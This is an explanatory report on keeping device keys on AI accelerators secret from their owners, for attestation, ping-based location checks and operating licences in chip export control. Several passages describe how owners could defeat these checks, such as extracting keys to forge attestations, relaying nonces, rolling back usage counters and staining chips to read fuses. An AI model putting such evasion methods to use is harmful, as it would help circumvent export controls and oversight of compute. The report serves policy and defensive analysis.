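# Secure memory for keeping private keys on AI chips secret from the chips' owners

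## Why governance mechanisms need a secret that the chip's owner cannot read

An AI accelerator is a specialised chip that does the arithmetic behind training and running AI models. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands of them. Accelerators are expensive, easy to count and made in very few factories, so several proposals for governing AI focus on them. Under these proposals, an accelerator would prove its identity, report its state truthfully, or stop working without a current permission, even against its owner's wishes. "Owner" here means whoever has lawful or physical control of the chip, from a data-centre operator to a smuggler's customer. Most of these proposals depend on a private key, a number stored in the chip that the owner must not be able to read. The key is kept in secure memory, which retains its contents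 without power and which only one designated part of the chip can read or change.

In March 2026 a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment over AI servers that allegedly went to China without an export licence. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth reached China in a few weeks of spring 2025 alone. To deceive the manufacturer's auditors, the defendants allegedly put thousands of non-working replicas where the real servers were supposed to be. Before a Commerce Department inspection, two men allegedly loosened serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moved them onto the replicas.

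Stickers can be removed, so an inspector could instead query the accelerator electronically for its identity and the firmware it is running (the low-level software that starts and controls a chip). But the owner controls every connection to the chip and gains from a false reply. The owner can also copy the serial number, the firmware file and any answer the chip has given before. A remote inspector can therefore trust a reply only if it depends on something the owner cannot copy, which is hard to arrange with anything the owner can read.

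A version of this exchange already runs in data centres. NVIDIA's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, takes measurements signed on the GPU and compares them with the values that genuine firmware should produce. This check covers the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not the older Hopper chips. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that some AI cloud providers outside the United States will have to use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that, days later, congressional leaders cleared the Chip Security Act and two related bills for inclusion in the annual defence package, which has yet to pass.

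### Keys, signatures and certificates

A digital signature scheme starts from a matched pair of numbers. The private key, sk, makes signatures. The public key, pk, checks them, and anyone may have it. There are two operations:

s = Sign(sk, m)

Verify(pk, m, s) = accept or reject

Here m is the message and s is the signature, which is a number. Verify accepts if s came from running Sign on m with the matching private key, and the check fails if even one character of m is changed. The scheme must also leave no practical way to forge a signature on a new message, even for someone who has pk and many earlier signatures, including signatures on messages they chose. A chip's owner is in roughly that position, because they can send the chip as many questions as they like.

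A small example shows how RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, works. Let the public key be the pair (33, 3) and the private key be 7. To sign the message 2, the signer raises it to the 7th power, which gives 128, and keeps the remainder after division by 33, which is 29. Anyone with the public key can check the signature by cubing 29 to get 24,389 and dividing by 33. The remainder is 2, the original message. Working out the private key from the public key requires factoring 33 into 3 × 11, which is easy here but infeasible with ordinary computers when the number has six hundred digits. Practical schemes first reduce the message to a hash, a short fingerprint of fixed length that changes if any part of the message changes, so they can sign a firmware image of any size.

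None of this arithmetic helps if the owner can read the 7.

A valid signature shows that the signer had sk, but not whose key it is. To link the key to a chip, the manufacturer uses its own private key to sign a certificate, a message stating that a particular public key belongs to the accelerator with a particular serial number. An inspector who already has the manufacturer's public key uses it to run Verify on the certificate, then runs Verify on the chip's report using the public key in the certificate.

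To check a chip, the authority (the regulator, manufacturer or group of states that relies on the answer) sends it a nonce, a number used once. The chip joins the nonce to the hash of its firmware, signs the result with its device key, the private key unique to that chip, and returns it with the certificate. The authority checks the signatures on the reply and the certificate, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and looks for the firmware hash on a list of approved versions. Without the nonce, the owner could record one valid reply and replay it for years. The signed reply is called an attestation. According to NVIDIA's documentation, attestation serves to prove that a GPU is genuine and runs authentic firmware.

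An owner who has copied sk out of the chip can perform the chip's half of this exchange on a laptop, with any nonce and any firmware hash, and every check will pass. In the alleged scheme above, a laptop in the warehouse could have stood in for every server whose keys the owner had copied. Even if the key stays secret, the owner can forward the question over the internet to the real chip in another country and send back its genuine reply, so location checks also time the reply.

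### Who measures the firmware

The main firmware cannot be trusted to produce the signed claim about firmware on its own, because an altered version could supply the hash of the unaltered one. Secure boot therefore starts from a small piece of code that the manufacturer fixes in the silicon. That code checks the signature on the first piece of firmware and runs it only if the check succeeds. The first piece then checks the next, and so on until the chip is fully running. For attestation, the chip also records the hash of each piece as it loads.

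Nothing checks the fixed code at the bottom. That code and the hardware beneath it form the root of trust, which every later check assumes is correct. *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, a post by Flashbots, which builds infrastructure for the Ethereum blockchain, counts the embedded signing key as part of that root. It points out that as many as ten parties may gain access to a chip during packaging, testing and the other steps before delivery.

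The chip also needs a component that can use the key. In the simplest arrangement, this is a security processor, a small, isolated processor that alone may use the device key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes such processors as limited to a few functions, mainly encrypting, decrypting, signing and checking signatures. Much of their appeal is that they are small, so there is less to get wrong, and flaws in the main processor are less likely to expose the key.

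A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area that can run arbitrary programs while protecting their code and data from the rest of the machine, including the machine's administrator. Cloud companies use TEEs to run customers' software without being able to see the customers' data. According to Intel's documentation for its attestation service, a GPU's TEE relies on another TEE in the host computer's main processor to establish trust in the GPU and to manage the data passing between the two. This gives the owner a second place to attack.

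A secret key is necessary for a believable remote report but not sufficient. In both designs, the part that signs can work perfectly and still receive corrupted input, in which case it produces a valid signature on a false statement. O'Gara and colleagues describe this limit for the simpler design.

### What secure memory has to guarantee

A governed chip would have to store other values besides the device key, and they need different protection. Confidentiality means the owner cannot read a stored value. Integrity means the owner cannot change it. Freshness means the owner cannot replace it with an older value that was once genuine.

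| Stored item | Confidentiality | Integrity | Freshness | What the owner gains if protection fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device key | Yes | Less pressing: overwriting it costs the chip its identity | No | Signs any report, on any machine |
| Authority's public key | No | Yes | Only once the authority has changed keys | Signs their own permissions |
| Usage counter | No | Yes | Yes | Hides work the chip has already done |
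| Lowest permitted firmware version | No | Yes | Yes | Reinstalls old firmware with a known flaw |

Anyone may read the authority's public key, but the chip's owner must not be able to replace it. The chip uses this key to check that messages come from the authority. One such message is an operating licence, a signed and limited permission without which the chip stops or slows down. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a design in which circuits spread across the chip switch on essential logic only after recent authorisation. An owner who could overwrite the public key in a licensed chip with one of their own making could issue themselves licences indefinitely, even if no secret had leaked.

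Encryption does not ensure freshness, which means that the stored data is the latest version. Suppose a chip keeps its running total of work in a flash memory chip, encrypted and signed. The owner copies the flash contents when the counter stands at 1,000 hours, runs the accelerator to 9,000, and writes the old copy back. The owner never has to decrypt anything, and the old copy's signature is still valid. O'Gara and colleagues address this with monotonic counters, components whose value can only rise, even across a loss of power. One variant burns one fuse for each step, which suits rare events such as licence activations but would be unworkable for counting arithmetic operations.

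They also judge that the configuration memory in ordinary chips nearly meets the requirements for secure memory. It would still need to allow more frequent rewriting, which is a manageable engineering problem, and to be more secure, which is harder because the attacker is the chip's owner.

### The owner as attacker

A threat model is a statement of who might attack a system and with what means. Most secure hardware is designed to protect its owner. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter in Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes the standard example, the hardware security module in which a bank keeps the keys that protect customers' PINs. The bank wants the module to work, so it puts it in a guarded computer room and reloads the keys itself after maintenance. The difficult opponent is the maintenance engineer, who might disable a sensor on one visit and extract the keys on the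 next.

Cloud trusted execution environments (TEEs) give some protection against the operator, but not against physical attacks. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) describes current TEEs as relying on an honest manufacturer and on people with physical access choosing not to attack. Chip governance cannot rely on the chip's owner choosing not to attack, and a foreign buyer may well doubt that the manufacturer is honest.

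An owner trying to extract the key has advantages that the bank's engineer lacks. Nobody is watching, and the owner has unlimited time to cut the chip open, cool it, lower its power supply or monitor its electrical behaviour. The owner also has many identical chips. A company with ten thousand can destroy fifty while learning where the key sits and what triggers the alarms, whereas an attacker with only one has to succeed on the first attempt. If every chip has its own key, each extraction yields only one key, but the same method can be used on the other chips. Money is unlikely to be an obstacle, because a laboratory and a crate of ruined accelerators would be a minor expense next to purchases of $2.5 billion. O'Gara and colleagues note that the tools are also getting cheaper, including the electron microscopes that image a chip's structure and the focused ion beams that can alter it after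 manufacture.

This reversal has precedents. Pay-television companies sent smartcards to subscribers, some of whom wanted to clone them. Printer makers put chips in toner cartridges to keep rival suppliers out. Anderson credits the long contests between these companies and their attackers with much of the progress in smartcard protection. These cases are a useful guide, but attackers have much more to gain from an AI chip's key than from a cloned television card, which was worth the price of a subscription.

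Owners also differ in how far they would go to tamper with a chip. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Washington think tank CNAS, distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial contexts. A practical way to tell these contexts apart is to ask what the owner would lose if caught tampering.

A cloud company in the United States that monitors its own GPUs to find faults is a minimally adversarial owner. It has contracts and a reputation to protect, and a regulator can act against it. It might neglect an update or slightly distort a report, but it is unlikely to dissolve a chip's packaging in acid. The security features already on sale are probably adequate for such an owner.

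If the allegations are true, the Southeast Asian company in the indictment fits the covert setting. It had to look compliant for the shipments to continue, so attacking the chips would have been worthwhile only if nobody noticed. Where occasional physical inspection is possible, CNAS suggests that tamper-evident hardware, which shows an inspector that someone has interfered with it, could be secure enough. The hair dryer complicates that advice a little, because an inspector checking for tampering must first know that they have the right machine, and the key was meant to establish that.

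An openly adversarial owner has nothing to lose if its tampering is discovered. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged a California businessman with smuggling more than $300 million worth of Nvidia servers to buyers who allegedly included the Chinese government, as Tom's Hardware reported in *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. The reported charges concern false paperwork, not tampering with chips. But a state that has the hardware and admits no inspectors could open as many chips as it liked. Evidence of tampering is useless if nobody can inspect the chips, so each chip has to withstand the attack or erase its keys without outside help.

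NVIDIA built Fleet Intelligence for customers who wanted to monitor their own machines, but is now requiring some customers to use it in order to catch smuggling. The customer installs the software that collects the data. CNAS warned in 2024 that commercial versions of these technologies generally do not aim to stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, and estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to close this gap.

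### Two questions

A chip may be able to keep a secret from someone who has physical access to it. Anderson reports that the best cryptographic modules in banking and government withstand every known type of physical attack. But those modules are small and produce little heat, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that much of the research on hardware security concerns low-power smartcards and microcontrollers. An AI accelerator draws hundreds of watts and has to shed the heat through whatever encloses it.

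The other question is whether the owner should accept such a secret. The buyer has paid for a machine that can produce evidence against them, and a long-standing objection is that people should control what their own machines report. The law has not always favored companies that lock their products, either. Anderson observes that in the fights over printer cartridges, the firms that locked the cartridges and the firms that broke the locks were both acting lawfully.

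## What the key does in attestation, location checks and operating licences

An owner who has copied the device key can defeat both attestation and location checks. The copied key does not help the owner get around an operating licence, because the authority signs the licence and the chip only checks the signature.

### Attestation

Attestation takes two messages, written in the symbols of the previous section. N is the nonce, h is the list of firmware hashes the chip recorded during startup, and N ‖ h is the two joined together.

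Authority to chip: N

Chip to authority: h, certificate, s = Sign(sk, N ‖ h)

If Verify(pk, N ‖ h, s) accepts, something that holds sk signed this list after the authority chose N. NVIDIA generates the reference values for checking h when it builds each version of the GPU's start-up firmware.

The laptop from the previous section, loaded with a copied key, could send the approved hashes while the GPU ran firmware that switched off a usage meter. Even a daily check would not detect the change.

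An authority that keeps a register could notice two machines using the same chip's key, so an owner would need a separate key for each chip they wanted to hide.

A cloud operator with a copied key could deceive its customers as well as regulators. A company renting GPUs may refuse to upload a valuable AI model until the GPU attests that its trusted execution environment is running. The operator could use the copied key to fake that attestation from an unprotected machine and then read the model. Customers therefore share regulators' interest in keeping the key secret from the operator.

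The chip can use the same key to sign reports about more than its firmware. O'Gara and colleagues describe compute accounting, in which meters on the chip record clock cycles or some other measure of activity and the chip signs the total. A regulator could use the totals to check whether a training run had crossed a reporting threshold. But an owner who had the key could sign a false total.

They also describe a cap on how many accelerators can work together. Each chip would check the cryptographic identity of its neighbours before exchanging data with them, and would refuse connections beyond a limit that only the authority could raise. With a copied key, an unlisted chip could join under a listed chip's name. A few compromised chips might be enough for an attacker, since they could carry training updates between clusters that the rules keep apart.

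### Location checks

Nothing in the attestation reply depends on where the chip is. To find out, the authority can use a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, which sends the nonce and times the signed reply. If the round trip takes time t and the signal travels at speed v, the distance d to whatever signed the reply is limited by

d ≤ v × t / 2

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so in a round trip of 10 milliseconds a signal can travel at most 2,000 km, or 1,000 km each way. In a vacuum, light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, which raises the one-way limit to 1,500 km.

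The safe limit is 1,500 km, because it holds whatever link the owner builds. The 1,000 km limit assumes that the signal went through ordinary fibre all the way, but an owner could use a radio or satellite link, where signals travel at almost the speed of light in a vacuum. Honest replies will usually take longer than the straight-line distance requires, because cables bend, routers add delays and the chip needs time to sign. Each millisecond spent signing adds 150 km to the safe limit. The landmark could subtract the time a genuine chip normally needs to sign, but an owner who had copied the key onto a faster processor could then appear closer than they were.

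Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes an explanation by Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, that uses the example of a chip meant for Malaysia. A landmark in Singapore would be about 300 km from Kuala Lumpur and about 2,600 km from Shenzhen, where vendors have openly sold restricted NVIDIA chips. A reply from Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre, and at least 17 even at the speed of light in a vacuum. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out Shenzhen, though it does not show that the chip is in Kuala Lumpur. Landmarks in several cities would each give a circle, and the chip should lie where the circles overlap.

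Delay works against an owner who tries to cheat this method, because it can make a chip seem farther from the landmark than it is but never nearer. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, cites critics who object that owners could spoof a location with virtual private networks, proxies or artificial delays, but all three slow the chip's replies. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a regulator could assume the worst about any chip whose replies are too slow. That rule would also penalise honest owners who have congested connections or are close to a restricted country's border.

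The critics have a better case against systems that estimate a distance than against those that only set an upper limit on it. Several published methods get a tighter answer by converting delays into distances using typical internet speeds. Suppose 10 milliseconds normally corresponds to 500 km in some region. An owner who rents a private fibre with a straighter route could make a chip 900 km away look as if it were 500 km away. O'Gara and colleagues suggest defending against this with many measurements from many landmarks. A regulator would still have to choose between a loose limit that physics guarantees and a tight estimate that depends on network conditions.

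Suppose the chips meant for Kuala Lumpur are in Shenzhen, and the owner has left one ordinary computer in Malaysia. If that computer forwards each nonce to Shenzhen and sends back the chips' genuine reply, the detour adds at least about 17 milliseconds, and the check fails. The chips also cannot sign replies in advance, as long as the owner cannot predict the nonce. But if the computer has copies of the keys, it can sign each nonce itself, and the check passes because the landmark measures the distance to the computer. O'Gara and colleagues conclude that this kind of location check can succeed only if owners cannot read their chips' private keys.

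Because a key could be extracted, Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each GPU by a hardware fingerprint instead. In small tests, they re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy. But a working system would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands of nearly identical chips and cope with owners who try to imitate a fingerprint.

Location checks have gaps even when the key is perfectly protected. CSIS notes that some data centres have no outside internet connection and that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip's failure to respond is weak evidence that it was smuggled. A chip's location also shows little about who is using it, since a GPU in Singapore could be working for an American university or, over the internet, for a Chinese military contractor.

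The cost of location checks looks manageable. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSIS estimates that a worldwide network of 100 to 500 landmarks would add $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, although a demonstration on NVIDIA's H100 chips used servers from Google's cloud, which suggests that regulators could rent much of the network.

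In September 2026 researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) judged ping-based checks, backed by physical inspections, to be the most robust and feasible option. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* presents the checks as a way to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, and warns that the checks' shortcomings have had too little attention. The key still needs to be well protected even though an inspector follows up each failure, because a copied key produces a pass, which nobody follows up. Inspectors who visited only the sites that failed would never see the computer in Kuala Lumpur, so they would also have to visit some sites that passed, chosen at random.

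### Operating licences

With an operating licence, the authority produces the signature. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) gives the most detailed public design. It is called offline licensing because the chip needs no permanent connection to the authority. An owner whose chips are cut off from the internet could email a list of device IDs and carry the licences back to the chips.

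A licence in this design is a small file containing one chip's ID, a licence number, an allowance of clock cycles and the authority's signature over all three. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which is a little under a week of continuous use at 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100.

After secure boot, the chip looks in its memory for a licence and makes four checks:

1. The device ID must match the chip's own. Otherwise one licence would unlock thousands of chips.
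2. The licence number must be higher than any the chip has already used. Otherwise the owner could load the same file every week.
3. The allowance must be reasonable. A negative number, for example, might confuse the meter.
4. The signature must verify under the authority's public key. The firmware contains this key, so the manufacturer's signature on the firmware protects it from alteration.

If the licence passes, the chip records the licence number, adds the allowance to its meter and starts work. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. At zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence. If it finds none, it stays halted.

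Licences expire with use rather than on a set date, because any AI chip can count its own cycles. Enforcing a date would require a clock that the owner could not set back. The drawback is that an unused licence never expires, so an owner who expected the authority to cut them off could save up licences in advance and keep their chips running for months afterwards.

Memory is a harder problem than the arithmetic. The chip must be able to check that its record of used licences is current, or the owner could restore an old copy. Petrie suggests keeping the record in spare fuses, but a chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence used up one fuse, a chip with a hundred spare fuses could take a new licence about every 18 days over a five-year working life. Longer licences would save fuses, but the authority's refusal to issue a new one would then take longer to have an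 effect. The leftover allowance raises the same problem. Petrie's simplest version does not try to store it safely, so an owner whose chip loses power on the second day of a week's licence loses the rest of the week.

Petrie also offers a variant that needs no record of old licences. Each time the chip starts, it generates a random number and puts it in a request. The owner passes the request to the authority, which signs it and sends it back as a licence. The chip accepts only a licence containing the number it has just generated. The number serves the same purpose as the nonce in attestation, except that here the chip generates it and the authority signs it. It need not be secret, since the owner carries it to the authority, but the owner must not be able to choose it or make the chip repeat it. The drawback is that the chip needs a new licence every time it starts.

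### Signing and checking

In the small RSA example of the previous section, the public key was (33, 3) and the private key was 7. A chip that attests has to contain the 7, whereas a licensed chip contains only the 33 and the 3, and the authority keeps the 7 in a vault. The owner could dissolve the licensed chip's packaging and read every bit of its memory with an electron microscope, but this would not help them sign a new licence. They would learn only the public key, a device ID that they already needed for requesting licences, and a count of licences used.

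A chip that signs must hold a secret. A chip that only checks needs memory and circuits that nobody else can alter.

An owner who wants to escape a licence therefore has to alter the chip. They could replace the authority's public key with their own, give many chips the same device ID, reset the record of used licences, cut a wire to the meter or disable the circuit that halts the chip. Software can use a copied signing key anywhere, even if the original chip has been destroyed, but an alteration has to work on the accelerator itself, which must still train models at full speed afterwards. Petrie expects physical attacks to require expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably across thousands of chips.

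This seems right for attacks with probes and ion beams, but it is less reassuring about software. If the manufacturer signs a firmware version with a flaw that lets the owner skip the licence check, every chip that can still load that version is open to the same attack, with no physical tampering needed. Petrie proposes testing each release thoroughly, fixing any flaw quickly and raising the lowest version that the chip will accept. But raising that minimum requires an update, and an owner who wants to escape the licence has good reason not to install it.

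The scheme still depends on a secret. Anyone who obtained the authority's private key could issue licences for every chip in the scheme, whereas a stolen device key exposes one chip. Theft of the manufacturer's firmware-signing key would be just as dangerous. But a regulator can keep its key in a guarded building, far from the owner's laboratory. Petrie also suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two thirds of an approved group, so that one stolen key would not be enough to issue a licence.

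This table shows Petrie's ranking of the hardware features the design needs, with a last column added to show whether each feature requires the chip to keep a secret from its owner.

| Feature | What it is for | Petrie's ranking | Secret on the chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware verification and rollback protection | Stops altered firmware, and old versions without the licence check | High | No |
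| Non-volatile memory that an attacker cannot easily change | Holds the device ID and the record of used licences | High, unless the chip requests a licence at every start | No |
| Attestation of the lowest permitted firmware version and of licence use | Shows the authority that the chip has updated and that the owner is not saving licences | Medium | Yes |
| Redundant usage meters | Expose tampering with any one meter | Medium | No |
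| Tamper evidence or tamper-proofing | Reveals physical attacks, or destroys the chip during one | Medium | No |

Attestation brings the device key back into the design. An owner of chips sold years ago could keep the old firmware, which doesn't require a licence, so the authority would want signed proof that the firmware had been updated. Signed reports of licence use would also make it harder for owners to save up licences. A licence doesn't show where a chip is, so an accomplice in Malaysia could apply for licences on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen and send the files on. Petrie relies on surprise inspections to catch this, after which the authority would stop issuing licences for the missing chips. To check a chip's location remotely, a regulator would need a signed and timed reply from it.

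A new chip can refuse to run without permission, and never hold a device key, if the manufacturer installs the licensing firmware in the factory and raises the minimum firmware version before sale. Without that key, though, the authority could not tell remotely where the chip was or how its owner was using it.

Petrie thought, based on NVIDIA's public documents, that the H100 probably already had the features in the two "high" rows, although the documents did not give the number of spare fuses. Petrie estimated that a working prototype would take three months, and that a firmware update could bring licensing to existing chips within a year. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, which sells customers licences to unlock functions of processors they already own, as a licensing system already in use. However, Intel was selling extra features and did not need to stop a hostile government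 from running the chip.

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA's monitoring service combines attestation with some form of location check. The company introduced it in 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. The customer installs an open-source program, the agent, on each server. The agent collects readings such as temperature, power use, workload and errors, and sends them to NVIDIA's cloud service. Its access is read-only, so it cannot change the server's settings.

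For attestation, the agent sends the GPU's signed measurements to a separate NVIDIA verification service, daily or on demand, and the service returns a pass or a fail. The agent doesn't need to be trusted for this part, because an owner who rewrote the agent still could not forge the GPU's signature. However, NVIDIA's technical description mentions signatures only for these measurements, and the other readings pass through software on a machine the owner controls.

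It is less clear how the service establishes location. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it uses server data and communication delay. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that NVIDIA has not specified the method it will use in audits. The check locates the key only if the GPU signs the reply that NVIDIA times. If the agent answers by itself, the check locates only a server running the agent, and an owner could fool it without extracting the key.

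The service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, which is fewer than some individual data centres hold. The 30 November requirement applies to "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out computing power for AI. They must use the service when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security conducts audits. NVIDIA will also visit customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that NVIDIA has not disclosed any enforcement procedures or penalties, and TecnoAndroid found no timetable either.

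NVIDIA has not published a requirement that the keys withstand an owner who attacks the chip. The service should still catch a careless smuggler, who would have to explain why a thousand GPUs had stopped reporting. NVIDIA limits attestation to its two newest generations, which weakens the service further, but that limit comes from the product rather than the chips. James Petrie told Transformer that NVIDIA's documentation shows that its processors already contain the necessary key, and the location demonstration ran on H100s, which belong to the older Hopper generation.

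### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make such checks a condition of export. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others introduced a matching bill in the House. FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026. In June, Huizenga proposed similar text as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

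On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed for the final defence package. Eastland reports that the bill went into the package with minimal changes. As of 5 December the negotiators had not released the text and neither chamber had voted on it, although Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Until the final wording appears, the June amendment is a useful guide to it.

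Under Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, the Commerce Secretary would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on AI data-centre chips sent abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. The definition covers:

- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site;
- periodic attestations by an American company, or another that the Secretary considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for;
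- ping-based location checks using a trusted landmark server and secure software or firmware;
- any other method that can demonstrate with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

The attestations in this list are statements by companies, not signed by the chip. Only the ping option clearly depends on a device key, and the Secretary could leave it out. Exporters might then comply by sending people to count servers. The defendants in the New York indictment allegedly used replicas and a hair dryer to get around that kind of check.

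The June text does not require keys to be kept secret from a chip's owner. Its ping option calls for "secure" software or firmware but does not define "secure". The text also limits the mechanisms to techniques that are feasible on the date of enactment, and it cannot be read as directing the Secretary to mandate a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. Better key storage is such a change, so the ping option would have to work with whatever protection manufacturers have already built into their chips.

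Under the Chip Security Act, the Secretary would have two years from enactment to assess ways of preventing tampering, including their cost, their effect on performance and what an attacker would have to spend to defeat them at scale. The Secretary could then require improved mechanisms within a further two years. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, calculates that better protection might not become compulsory until about four years after the Act passes. The March version of the bill had already doubled the initial deadline from the original 180 days, and had made it optional, rather than mandatory, for the Secretary to require the improvements.

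The June text also loosened the rules on reporting. The March text required the Secretary's final rule to make companies report any failure to confirm a chip's location, including evidence of attempted tampering. Under the June text, the rule only "may include" such a requirement. A duty to report tampering would not stop an owner from extracting a key, but it would make it an offence not to report an opened chip.

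Operating licences are even further off. The June text cannot be read as directing the Secretary to require anything that might hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch, and this presumably includes a licence that halts the chip when the licence expires. The text also exempts chips inside the United States, so a smuggler who bought chips there might never face a check.

Industry and its critics have argued mostly about whether tracking is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements potentially infeasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster later said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the opposite. The representatives put nothing in writing, but NVIDIA's decision to impose a tracking tool on its customers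 makes the association's position hard to maintain. Neither side was discussing whether tracking would still work against an owner with a laboratory.

The government's own part would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, costing $12 million up to 2031. They would write the regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare the reports to Congress.

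## Where a key is stored on a chip without power

An accelerator can spend weeks without power between the factory and the data centre, and it must keep its device key throughout. The memory that holds the key must also meet the other requirements in the first section. Only one component can have access to it, it must resist alteration, and it must allow more frequent rewriting than ordinary configuration storage does.

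O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to prevent the rest of the chip from reading what the designated component stores. A designer can wire the memory only to that component, or the component can encrypt whatever it stores. Encryption allows the use of cheap memory elsewhere on the circuit board, but at least one secret, such as the encryption key, must still be stored on the chip itself.

According to *Defense-in-Depth* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2019), the main weakness of permanent memory is that the data stay in place while the chip is switched off and none of its defences are running. An owner can then take the chip apart slowly and look for the bits under a microscope. How hard that is depends on what physically holds a bit.

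### Mask ROM, fuses and antifuses

The factory prints every chip of a given design from the same set of patterns, known as masks. In mask ROM (read-only memory), these patterns contain the data. A connection means 1, and a gap means 0. Software cannot change these bits. But every chip made from the same masks has the same bits, so mask ROM cannot hold a key unique to one chip.

Mask ROM suits the start-up code and the authority's public key. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie puts public keys in mask ROM because nobody can misconfigure them there after manufacture, as might happen with antifuses. But if its private key leaks, the authority cannot replace the matching public key in chips it has already approved.

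A device key has to be written after the masks have patterned the chip, and it can be stored in electronic fuses or antifuses. An electronic fuse is a narrow strip of metal or polysilicon. A strong current pushes the strip's atoms along until it breaks, so an intact strip can stand for 0 and a broken one for 1. An antifuse starts as an insulator, often the thin oxide layer inside a standard transistor, and a high voltage creates a permanent conducting path through it.

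In either kind of memory, the chip can turn a 0 into a 1 but cannot turn a 1 into a 0. If it has power, it can destroy a key by turning all the remaining 0s into 1s. An owner who gained control of the programming circuit could also add 1s to a stored public key. A designer can make this detectable by storing each bit next to its opposite, so that 01 and 10 are valid pairs and 11 shows that someone has interfered.

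Antifuses are harder to read from the outside than fuses. Rahman and colleagues explain that an ordinary scanning electron microscope can distinguish broken fuses from intact ones. If the antifuses sit between two metal layers, the attacker has to prepare thin cross-sections for a different type of microscope, which is difficult but not impossible.

In *Tamper Resistance*, Anderson describes stripping a chip layer by layer and staining it until the fuses become visible. This destroys the chip, so Anderson considers the attack of limited interest when every device has a different key. For AI chips, its usefulness depends on what the owner wants. A smuggler who wants to run an accelerator in Shenzhen while someone in Malaysia answers requests with its key gains nothing by destroying the accelerator. A cloud operator who wants to fake attestations to customers needs only the key, and could destroy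 one chip to get it.

Antifuses are also available on the newest manufacturing processes, which chipmakers label in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, links the newest AI accelerators to its 2 and 3 nm processes in its 2025 annual report. AnySilicon's *eMemory's NeoFuse OTP Qualifies on TSMC's N3P Process* (2025) announced one-time-programmable memory for an enhanced 3 nm process, in arrays of up to 4K × 40 bits. The largest array can hold 640 keys of 256 bits each. Synopsys, which sells antifuse memory for storing encryption keys, lists its product as proven on TSMC's 5 nm process.

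### Flash and its successors

A flash memory cell is a transistor with an extra electrode, the floating gate, sealed inside insulation. A high voltage forces electrons through the insulation onto the floating gate, where they can stay for years. Their charge changes how the transistor conducts. The chip can remove the electrons and write again, but each cycle slightly damages the insulation.

Flash would meet the demand for frequent rewriting, but accelerator makers cannot put it on their main chip. *Understanding the Security Landscape of Embedded Non-Volatile Memories* (Tisha and Guin, 2025) attributes the difficulty to flash's thin insulating layer, which is hard to shrink further, and to the cost of combining flash with other circuits. TechInsights judges in *Renesas, TSMC Embed Fast MRAM* that flash built into processors is unlikely to advance beyond 28 nm. TSMC has made a similar point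 about the economics, according to Clarke's *TSMC offers 22nm RRAM, taking MRAM on to 16nm*.

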